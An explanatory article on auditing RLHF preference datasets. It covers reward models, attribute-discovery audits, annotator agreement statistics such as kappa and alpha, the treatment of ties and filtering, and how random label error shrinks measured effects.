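# Annotator disagreement and label noise in audits of preference data

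## Preference datasets and how they are audited

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgements about which of two responses is better. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses that language models wrote to the same prompt, and the developer trains the chatbot towards the kind of response people chose. The stored comparisons form a preference dataset. An audit of such a dataset measures which attributes differ between the chosen and rejected responses. An attribute is any property a reader could describe, such as length, use of bullet points, politeness or refusal to answer. People who compare the same responses often disagree, and how much an audit can establish depends on why they disagree.

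### Preference pairs and who labels them

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response an annotator chose. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows an easy pair, in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Other pairs are much harder. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's accompanying textbook, reproduces two responses that ChatGPT offered during ordinary use, and uses their similar content to illustrate how noisy such data can be. Because the label only compares the two responses, an annotator can choose one even when both are wrong.

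Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, in which about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI labeled comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Other labels come from the public. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena), visitors give a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better response. Some developers use AI models as annotators instead because human data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000.

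Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. A common format is a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Developers then usually reduce these judgments to binary labels, so strong and weak preferences look the same in the training data. Meta tried to preserve the difference when training Llama 2 by requiring a larger score gap for strongly preferred responses, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, as Lambert recounts.

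### From labels to a reward model

The chatbot does not usually train on the labels directly. Developers first train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, or score, for a prompt and response. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

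where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73 percent, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50 percent.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

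As a second example, suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses that are identical except that one response in each pair uses a bulleted list, and they choose the list 73 times. The gap in scores that best fits these labels is ln(73/27), or about 1, so the reward model will learn to score a response about one point higher for using a list.

The developer next trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Using a list raises the score every time, even on prompts where an annotator would have preferred plain prose, so a chatbot that maximised its score would always use lists, rather than 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

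### What an audit is for

Even when a reward model predicts choices fairly well, its developer may not know why one response outscored another. An auditor examines the preference pairs to try to learn in advance what a model trained on them will be rewarded for.

The crudest way to audit a preference dataset is to compare averages for the chosen and rejected responses. In the audit in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the refusal rate was about 72 to 73 percent in both groups. Such similar refusal rates could arise in two ways. Annotators may rarely have had to choose between a refusal and an answer, because the two responses to a prompt nearly always both refused or both answered. Or they may have often had that choice and chosen each about equally often.

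*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences, which this kind of audit fails to do. Measurable preferences are the attributes that vary within the dataset's response pairs, and an auditor can list them without looking at the labels. Expressed preferences are the attributes that predict the label. An attribute that doesn't differ between the two responses in any pair cannot become an expressed preference, however much annotators care about it.

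The way a preference dataset's responses were generated affects what an audit of its labels can reveal about annotators' values. PRISM, which recruited a demographically varied group of annotators, and Community Alignment, a Meta dataset, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, researchers prompted a single model to write four responses with diverse values, and those pairs differ in substance, such as whether a response brings up environmental issues or social justice. An audit of PRISM's labels would therefore reveal little about its annotators' environmental values.

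Expressed preferences matter because a reward model can learn any attribute that predicts the label, whether or not that attribute influenced the annotator. In Community Alignment, emphasis on sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. Political opposition seems unlikely to explain this, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the data could still learn to penalise emphasis on sustainability where it is relevant.

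They also tested whether an audit's findings carry over to a reward model. Their audit of Arena data had found a strong tendency to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content. A reward model trained on that data picked the right response in only 8.9 percent of the safety items of RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing scores 25 percent. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal attribute was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety items rose to 46.2 percent, and performance on the rest of the test stayed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the reward model was learning the tendency the audit had found.

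### Discovering attributes with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues use a method that does not require a list of attributes in advance. They first remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, and shuffle which response is labeled A and which is labeled B.

An embedding model then converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting B's list from A's describes numerically how the two responses differ. A reader can't interpret the individual numbers, so Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Here it has 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. A feature is positive when A has more of something, negative when B does,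 and zero when the pair does not differ in that respect.

To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs on which the feature is strong and proposes a short description of what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". A second language model, given only the description, marks which response fits it better in 300 further pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass.

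Up to this point the labels have played no part. They enter in the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, σ is the logistic function, so the regression is in effect a tiny reward model whose only inputs are one attribute and length. Length has its own term because annotators in many datasets favour longer responses. Without that term, attributes that are merely correlated with length would appear to influence annotators' choices.

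The coefficient β is hard to interpret, so Movva and colleagues also report each attribute's effect as a change in win rate. They refit the regression with z replaced by 1 if A has more of the attribute and 0 if B has more, leaving out pairs that do not differ. They then compute the difference in A's predicted chance of winning between the two cases, holding length constant. In Arena data, the change is +19 percentage points for Markdown-style formatting (headings, lists, bold text) and −31 for refusal. Since the order of the responses is random, these figures correspond to the more formatted response winning about 59.5 percent of the time and the response that refuses winning about 34.5 percent.

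Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, which provides an outside check on the features. A language model judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair, compared with 33.3 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

A further test measured how well the features predict labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 across seven datasets. A full reward model trained on the same data reached only 0.766, and Movva and colleagues attribute part of its shortfall from a perfect score to noise in the comparisons.

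### Testing a fixed list with an AI annotator

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a list of 40 attributes, which it calls personality traits, though its software can also propose new ones. For every pair and every trait, an AI annotator (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments) marks which response shows the trait more, or marks both or neither. The auditor then compares these marks with the human labels. If people mostly chose the response that the AI annotator had marked as more verbose, the dataset encourages verbosity.

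Their main measure, strength, is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{strength} = \text{kappa} \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes one response from the other. Kappa measures how much the marks and the labels agree beyond chance. Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at one half because the AI annotator sees the responses in random order, so kappa equals twice the agreement rate, minus one. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is negative for traits that annotators tend to vote against.

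In 10,000 English-language Arena conversations, more structured formatting had the highest strength of any trait, at 0.17. The AI annotator found a difference in formatting in 7,082 of the pairs, a relevance of 0.71. Dividing 0.17 by 0.71 gives a kappa of about 0.24, which corresponds to about 62 percent agreement. Human annotators therefore preferred the less structured response in about 38 percent of the pairs that differed in formatting.

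The figure for formatting includes any part that is due to length, because strength does not control for word count. Greater verbosity ranked second, at 0.16, and concise responses in the same data tend to be less formatted.

The AI annotator's judgments are also open to doubt. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand for ten traits, without seeing the AI annotator's answers. When both they and the AI annotator found a difference between the responses, they picked the same response 89 percent of the time for structured formatting but only 64 percent for factual correctness. This lower agreement makes the strength of 0.11 reported for factual correctness hard to interpret. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI annotator may exaggerate the link between correctness and length or good formatting.

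Weighting by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the ranking. For example, the responses differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. The trait's kappa in those pairs was 0.74, the highest of any trait, but its strength after weighting is only 0.005.

The same weighting explains why the two methods seem to disagree about refusals. Refusal has the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found in Arena data, while Findeis and colleagues give it a strength of just −0.05. A change in win rate, like kappa, is roughly twice the rate of winning, minus one. The refusal attribute occurs in 16 percent of the pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, and multiplying the size of its effect, 0.31, by 0.16 gives 0.05. The match is partly luck, as the two teams filtered the Arena data differently. For formatting, which occurs in 45 percent of pairs, the same calculation gives 0.09,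 about half the strength of 0.17, and the control for length is one likely reason. Strength is the better guide for a developer who wants to know how the typical response will change, but it can hide large effects on rare and dangerous requests.

### What both methods assume about the label

Both methods take the label as given. The regression predicts it, and the strength calculation compares it with a second set of marks. In both cases, the auditor treats the label as a possibly noisy measurement of something that exists apart from the act of labelling, such as a preference the annotator holds. Both calculations exclude pairs that annotators declared a tie, so recorded indifference never counts towards an effect.

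Developers often justify a single reward score by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented as maximising a single number. But according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, human feedback satisfies essentially none of those axioms, because preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on context and framing.

Most preference datasets also hold only one label per pair, which makes the assumption difficult to check. Ouyang and colleagues had just one contractor label each comparison in most cases, because of cost, and acknowledged that repeated labels could help show where contractors disagree. MultiPref, which Findeis and colleagues also audited, is an exception, with five labels per pair: two from experts, two from non-experts and one from an AI model. In the Arena data, the 38 percent of choices that went against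 formatting could come from voters who clicked carelessly or from voters who dislike lists, and the recorded labels would look the same. Distinguishing the two requires a second label on the same pair, from another annotator or from the same one on another day.

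## How often annotators agree, and what the figures mean

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percent agreement, the share of the pairs they both labelled that received the same label from each. Inter-annotator agreement is agreement between different people, while intra-annotator agreement is agreement between the labels one person gives the same pair on two occasions. Almost all the figures that developers publish for preference data are inter-annotator.

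### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators label the same 200 preference pairs, with these results:

| | Annotator 2 chose A | Annotator 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chose A | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Annotator 1 chose B | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 126 of the 200 pairs, or 63 percent. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50 percent, so most of that figure tells us nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

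$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator picks A. In the table, each annotator picks A half the time. By chance, both would pick A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of pairs and B in another 25 percent, so e is 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.13/0.5 = 0.26, which is about a quarter of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

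When e is one half, the formula reduces to κ = 2a − 1, which Findeis and colleagues used. Preference data is usually close to this balanced case because the choice of which response appears as A is mostly arbitrary. The 60 to 75 percent agreement typical of preference labels therefore corresponds to a kappa between 0.2 and 0.5.

By a common convention, a kappa above 0.61 counts as substantial agreement and one above 0.81 as almost perfect. On balanced two-way choices, that means agreeing on more than 80 and 90 percent of pairs, respectively. In *SPOT* (2025), a collection of French Facebook comments, three people answered a yes-or-no question about each comment and reached a kappa of 0.80. They were applying a written definition, though, and preference annotators often have nothing as definite.

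Kappa also depends on how lopsided the answers are. If two annotators each mark 90 percent of responses as harmless, they will agree on 82 percent by chance, and an observed agreement of 85 percent gives a kappa of only 0.17. A similar effect probably occurs in HelpSteer2, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built at the chip company NVIDIA. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on several attributes. In the finished data, kappa was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness, but coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so they varied little.

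### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa can also be written as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the table above, that is 1 − 0.37/0.50, or 0.26 again. In this form it extends easily to graded scales, where some disagreements are worse than others. Quadratically weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

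O is the share of items that one annotator scored i and the other scored j, and E is the share expected by chance.

With quadratic weights on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, answers of −3 and 3 have a disagreement weight of 36. Answers of −1 and 1 have a weight of 4, and so do answers of 1 and 3, even though those two annotators prefer the same response. Most audits keep only the direction of a preference. A weighted kappa doesn't measure how often two annotators would agree on that direction, and the formula 2a − 1 does not apply to it.

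Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled labels instead of each annotator's own rates. For the table, the pool holds 200 labels for A and 200 for B. Two labels drawn from it differ with probability 200/399, or 0.501, which makes alpha 0.262. With this much data, the choice between alpha and kappa hardly matters. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) explains that alpha has the advantage of allowing any number of annotators, missing labels and any type of scale.

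### The early feedback datasets

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four texts. A labeler and one of the researchers picked the same text 44 percent of the time in a sentiment task and 38 percent of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. These figures are lower than 63 percent partly because chance agreement among four options is only 25 percent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. If all four options are equally popular, 60 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.47, equivalent to 73 percent agreement on two-way choices, and 38 percent agreement is equivalent to about 59 percent.

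For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a follow-up study on summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labelers closely and gave them regular feedback. The labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, excluding comparisons on which someone was indifferent. The researchers agreed among themselves about as often, at 73 percent, plus or minus 4 points.

Agreement depended heavily on how hard the comparison was. The researchers agreed on about 65 percent of comparisons between two summaries from the same model, and on about 80 percent when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some may have changed their answers because a colleague pointed out an error they had missed, but people also give way to each other in discussions, so the 95 percent figure is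 not a reliable estimate of how many disagreements were mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3 percent among a separate group hired from the same vendors to check whether the results carried over to other people. Only the first group had passed a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, so the screening evidently did not make labelers agree more.

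The best-known low figure comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. This figure doesn't directly measure how often two crowdworkers agree, and that rate can't be calculated from the released data, which has one annotator per prompt. The figure is based on about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 5 points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

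The researchers chose workers for the quality of their writing, without checking their labels, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But the researchers also dropped every comparison marked with the weakest available preference strength, which should have raised agreement.

### Ties

Counting ties differently can change an agreement figure by nearly 20 percentage points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two people agreed 63 percent of the time when a tie counted as a third possible answer, and 81 percent of the time when ties were excluded. Chance agreement is 33 percent with ties and 50 percent without them. Correcting for chance gives 0.45 and 0.62, a slightly smaller gap.

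The 37 percent disagreement consisted mostly of cases where one person chose a winner and the other a tie. These cases made up about 24 percent of all comparisons, and the two people chose opposite winners in about 13 percent. I calculated both figures from the percentages and the vote counts, in which 479 of 721 comparisons between two people's votes had no tie on either side.

Each Chatbot Arena visitor votes on their own conversation, so Zheng and colleagues could not measure agreement between voters and compared them with AI judges instead. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 64 percent of the time when ties were included and 87 percent when they were excluded.

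Ties account for even more of the disagreement in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of responses from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model. One group was made up of highly trained in-house annotators, and the other was hired from the general public. Each group marked the first response in a pair as better than the second, the same or worse. The groups agreed on 70 percent of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response and the other marked a tie.

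Yan and colleagues also report that, for "better" and "worse" verdicts alone, 77 percent matched and 6.5 percent were opposite. The remaining 16.5 percent must still include cases where one group called a tie. When both groups named a winner, they agreed in 77 of every 83.5 cases, or 92 percent. The same labels can therefore be reported as 70, 77 or 92 percent agreement. Some of the prompts were mathematics or logic questions, which probably raised agreement because a response to those can simply be wrong.

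Many preference datasets do not let annotators record a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) required annotators to choose one response unless both were too bad to compare, so that they would look harder at small differences. Some annotators may then find a real difference. Those who find none still have to pick, and two such people will pick opposite responses about half the time. An auditor who sees 30 percent disagreement in forced-choice data therefore can't assume that all of it reflects opposed preferences.

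### Newer datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose labels had previously been public only in combined form. MultiPref has four human labels per pair. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each annotator's preference from the scores that annotator gave the two responses. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

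They also counted "diverging" pairs, on which annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2, and the researchers attribute most of them to taste and ambiguous prompts rather than error. MultiPref looks more divided by both measures, but HelpSteer2 looks more divided when only pairs with strong preferences on both sides are counted, at 15 percent compared with 11 percent for MultiPref.

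The number of annotators affects such counts too. Suppose each annotator independently has an 80 percent chance of choosing the more popular response. Two annotators will disagree on 32 percent of pairs, while four will have at least one dissenter on 59 percent, even though each annotator is equally reliable in both cases. A share of "pairs with disagreement" therefore means little without the number of labels per pair.

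Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent source of human preference data released for models, as of 2026. One dataset in the series, HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has over 40,000 pairs and a weighted kappa of 0.890. The researchers calculated that kappa after discarding the labels that agreed least, so it is not good evidence that preference labelling is among the most reliable annotation tasks, as the figure alone would suggest.

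For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had at least ten people annotate each of 2,582 prompts so that others could study how preferences vary on a single prompt. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gives no agreement coefficient in its main text. Any coefficient calculated from the data would need to account for chance agreement near 25 percent, because annotators chose among four responses. The responses differed in values by design, so low agreement would not be a sign of careless work.

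The table gives the main figures and the choices behind them. "Third answer" means that two votes for a tie count as agreement, while a vote for a tie and a vote for a winner count as disagreement.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement | Ties | Filtering beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | 44% and 38% (chance 25%) | None; one choice of four | Low-quality workers dropped |
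| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 72% | Left out | None by agreement |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers | 72.6%; 77.3% in second group | Allowed in the rankings | First group screened |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | None | Weakest preferences dropped |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | Two experts | 63% (chance 33%) | Third answer | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | Two experts | 81% | Left out | None |
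| Zheng and colleagues, Arena | GPT-4 and voter | 64% with ties; 87% without | Both ways | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Trained group and public group | 70% | Third answer | None |
| *Diverging Preferences*, MultiPref | Annotators of the same pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 | A point on the scale | None |
| *Diverging Preferences*, HelpSteer2 | Annotators of the same pair | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Equal scores | None |
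| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Annotators of the same pair | Weighted kappa 0.489 | None | None |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Annotators of the same pair | Weighted kappa 0.878 | None | Outlying labels and contested pairs dropped |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Annotators of the same pair | Weighted kappa 0.890 | None | Outlying labels and contested pairs dropped |

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, student annotators agreed 70 percent of the time on which response was more helpful and 86 percent on which was less harmful. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 percent of pairs when judging only helpfulness, 66.5 percent when judging only safety, and 61.7 percent when combining the two into a single preference. In *HREF* (2024), which tests how well models follow instructions, human agreement averaged 67.0 percent but ranged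 from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task. A dataset's overall figure therefore depends partly on its mix of prompts.

Comparing one person with a group also tends to give a higher figure than comparing two individuals, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent in Stiennon and colleagues' data. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), in which crowdworkers rated single responses, reports an alpha of 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 and the workers' average. An AI annotator can match the average of a crowd better than a typical member does, so high AI–human agreement doesn't show that people agree with each other.

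### What filtering does to the figures

Filtering can greatly raise a published kappa, as it did for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected three to five preference labels per pair, and the raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. For each pair, it kept the three labels closest to each other and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. A pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be discarded because its closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. These steps removed 10 percent of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. It then dropped the 22 percent of remaining pairs whose average label rounded to zero, mostly close calls on which annotators had split, and this raised kappa to 0.878.

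A rise of this kind is nearly automatic. If the surviving labels are spread evenly over the six points of the scale, two labels picked at random from different pairs have an average squared difference of 9.3. The filter limits the average within any one pair to at most 2.7, the value when two labels match and the third is two points away. Weighted kappa must then be at least 1 − 2.7/9.3, or about 0.71, even if the annotators worked carelessly.

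The helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2* went through a similar process, with kappa rising from 0.465 to 0.706 and then 0.791. Part of that rise came from clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators, but the team and its vendor also excluded about half of all annotations. The public release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so *Diverging Preferences* had to use the original labels to calculate its kappa of 0.389. The kappa for HelpSteer2 ranges from 0.389 to 0.878, depending on the question and the stage of processing.

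This selection also affects any audit of the public release. If annotators were split over long answers on some prompts, many of the pairs they disagreed on will be missing. The audit can still describe what annotators agreed on, probably more precisely, but it will understate how much they disagree about an attribute.

Developers filter preference data because they expect cleaner labels to make better reward models, and the results for HelpSteer2 are consistent with that. A reward model trained on it scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73.9 percent for the same base model trained on HH-RLHF. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and guidelines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

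In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how agreement among annotators affects reward models. They used Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, some of which had many votes. One pair split 11 to 11, and another 22 to 0. From these comparisons they built four training sets of 2,000 each. One had the highest agreement available, one had the lowest, one had the same range of agreement as the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

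The model trained on data with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained only on high-agreement data. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree most when one summary is plainly better, and a model learns only superficial differences from such easy cases. The model trained on the lowest-agreement data did much worse than the rest.

The choice of training set also affected which qualities the reward models learned to favour. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. For relevance, the range-of-agreement model reached 0.74 and the high-agreement model 0.51. For factual consistency, the range-of-agreement model reached only 0.35 and the high-agreement model 0.75. Besides removing noise, filtering by agreement can therefore change which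 qualities a reward model learns to favour.

The result is evidence against filtering out every contested pair, but not against all filtering, because the lowest-agreement data performed so badly. The test comparisons were a random sample, which favours a model trained on a similar mixture, and the study covers only summaries. In their own attempts, Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including, and that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help.

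### Agreement with oneself

None of the human figures above comes from asking the same person twice, so a given level of agreement between people could reflect very different situations. For example, if two randomly chosen annotators agree on a pair of responses 63 percent of the time, every annotator might have the same 75.5 percent probability of choosing response A each time they are asked. Two people would then agree with probability 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. One person asked twice, with no memory of the first answer, would repeat it equally often.

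Inter-annotator agreement of 63 percent on a choice between A and B can arise in different ways. Each annotator might choose A 75.5 percent of the time, independently on each viewing, in which case intra-annotator agreement is also 63 percent. Or 75.5 percent of annotators might always choose A and the rest always choose B, in which case intra-annotator agreement is 100 percent.

Real annotators presumably fall somewhere in between, and showing them the same pairs twice would help establish where. The results can be hard to interpret, because annotators may remember a pair and repeat their earlier choice to be consistent, or may have thought about it since and changed their minds.

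It is easy to test whether AI annotators agree with themselves. Zheng and colleagues showed three models of the time the same two answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. GPT-4 was consistent in 65.0 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 percent and Claude-v1 in 23.8 percent, usually because the model favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because both answers came from GPT-3.5 and even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. Because the order changed, the test measured sensitivity to position as well as any randomness in the judgement.

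## Random error and the effects it hides

Annotators sometimes record a choice they would not defend. They misread a response, click the wrong button, or guess because it is late in a long shift. We can work out how these errors affect an audit most easily by assuming, for now, that they are the only cause of disagreement.

### The flip model

Suppose that all annotators prefer the same response in every pair, and that random error reverses each label with probability e, independently of the others. This probability is the flip rate. Two labels on the same pair agree if both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both wrong, with probability e². The agreement rate is therefore

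$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

which rearranges to

$$1 - 2e = \sqrt{2a - 1}$$

In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 percent of the time. Under this model, 2a − 1 is 0.26, its square root is 0.51, and the error rate e is about 0.245, so roughly one label in four is wrong.

The quantity 1 − 2e is also the factor by which random error shrinks an attribute effect. Take all the pairs whose responses differ in some attribute, and let p be the share in which annotators truly prefer the response with more of it. That response wins if annotators prefer it and the label is right, or if they prefer its rival and the label is wrong. Its recorded win rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so

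$$\text{recorded win rate} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Statisticians call this shrinking attenuation. If annotators truly prefer the more polite response in 53 percent of pairs, 3 points above an even split, then at 63 percent agreement the labels will show only 51.5 percent. (The change in win rate that Movva and colleagues report is twice the distance from an even split, so on their measure 6 points would shrink to 3.)

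Attenuation also limits how strong any attribute can look. An attribute that decided every choice would win only 75.5 percent of the labels, which gives a kappa of 0.51 instead of 1. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a score gap of only about 1.1 for that attribute, even though annotators never knowingly vote against it. If Arena voters slipped this often, the kappa of 0.24 for structured formatting would be nearly half the highest possible value.

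### How many pairs an audit needs

A 1.5-point effect is harder to tell from chance than a 3-point one. By the usual standard, an auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. This takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

pairs that differ in the attribute, where d is the distance of the recorded win rate from one half. Random error multiplies d by 1 − 2e, so it multiplies n by 1/(2a − 1). The table shows the result for a true win rate of 53 percent.

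| Agreement | Flip rate | Recorded win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 53.0% | 2,200 |
| 75% | 0.146 | 52.1% | 4,400 |
| 70% | 0.184 | 51.9% | 5,500 |
| 63% | 0.245 | 51.5% | 8,400 |
| 60% | 0.276 | 51.3% | 10,900 |

These counts exclude pairs that don't differ in the attribute, which are nearly all pairs when the attribute is rare. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that only 4 percent of pairs differed in whether a response gave substantive information about abortion. They could still detect a preference for such information because the effect was large (11 points on their measure). An auditor would need about 210,000 pairs to detect a 3-point effect in an attribute that rare at 63 percent agreement, which is more than the total of about 169,000 pairs in HH-RLHF.

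Auditors also test many traits at once, which raises the risk of false alarms. Findeis and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5 percent risk by the number of tests. For a two-sided test of 40 traits, that correction would raise the number of pairs needed from 8,400 to about 17,700.

The figures for 63 percent agreement may be too optimistic for HH-RLHF itself. The square root assumes that both parties to the comparison make errors equally often, but one party was Anthropic's own researchers. If the two flip rates differ, the general formula is

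$$2a - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2)$$

In the extreme case where the researchers made no random errors, the crowdworkers' flip rate is 0.37, which shrinks the effects measured from their labels to 0.26 of their true size. Detecting a true 3-point effect then takes about 32,000 pairs.

Collecting extra labels for the same pairs is an inefficient remedy. With a flip rate of 0.245, the majority of three labels is wrong 15 percent of the time, and an auditor would need about 4,500 pairs, or 13,400 labels, compared with 8,400 labels if each pair gets one. Labeling new pairs is more efficient for detecting effects, but the auditor still needs some repeated pairs to estimate the flip rate.

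### Evidence from conjoint surveys

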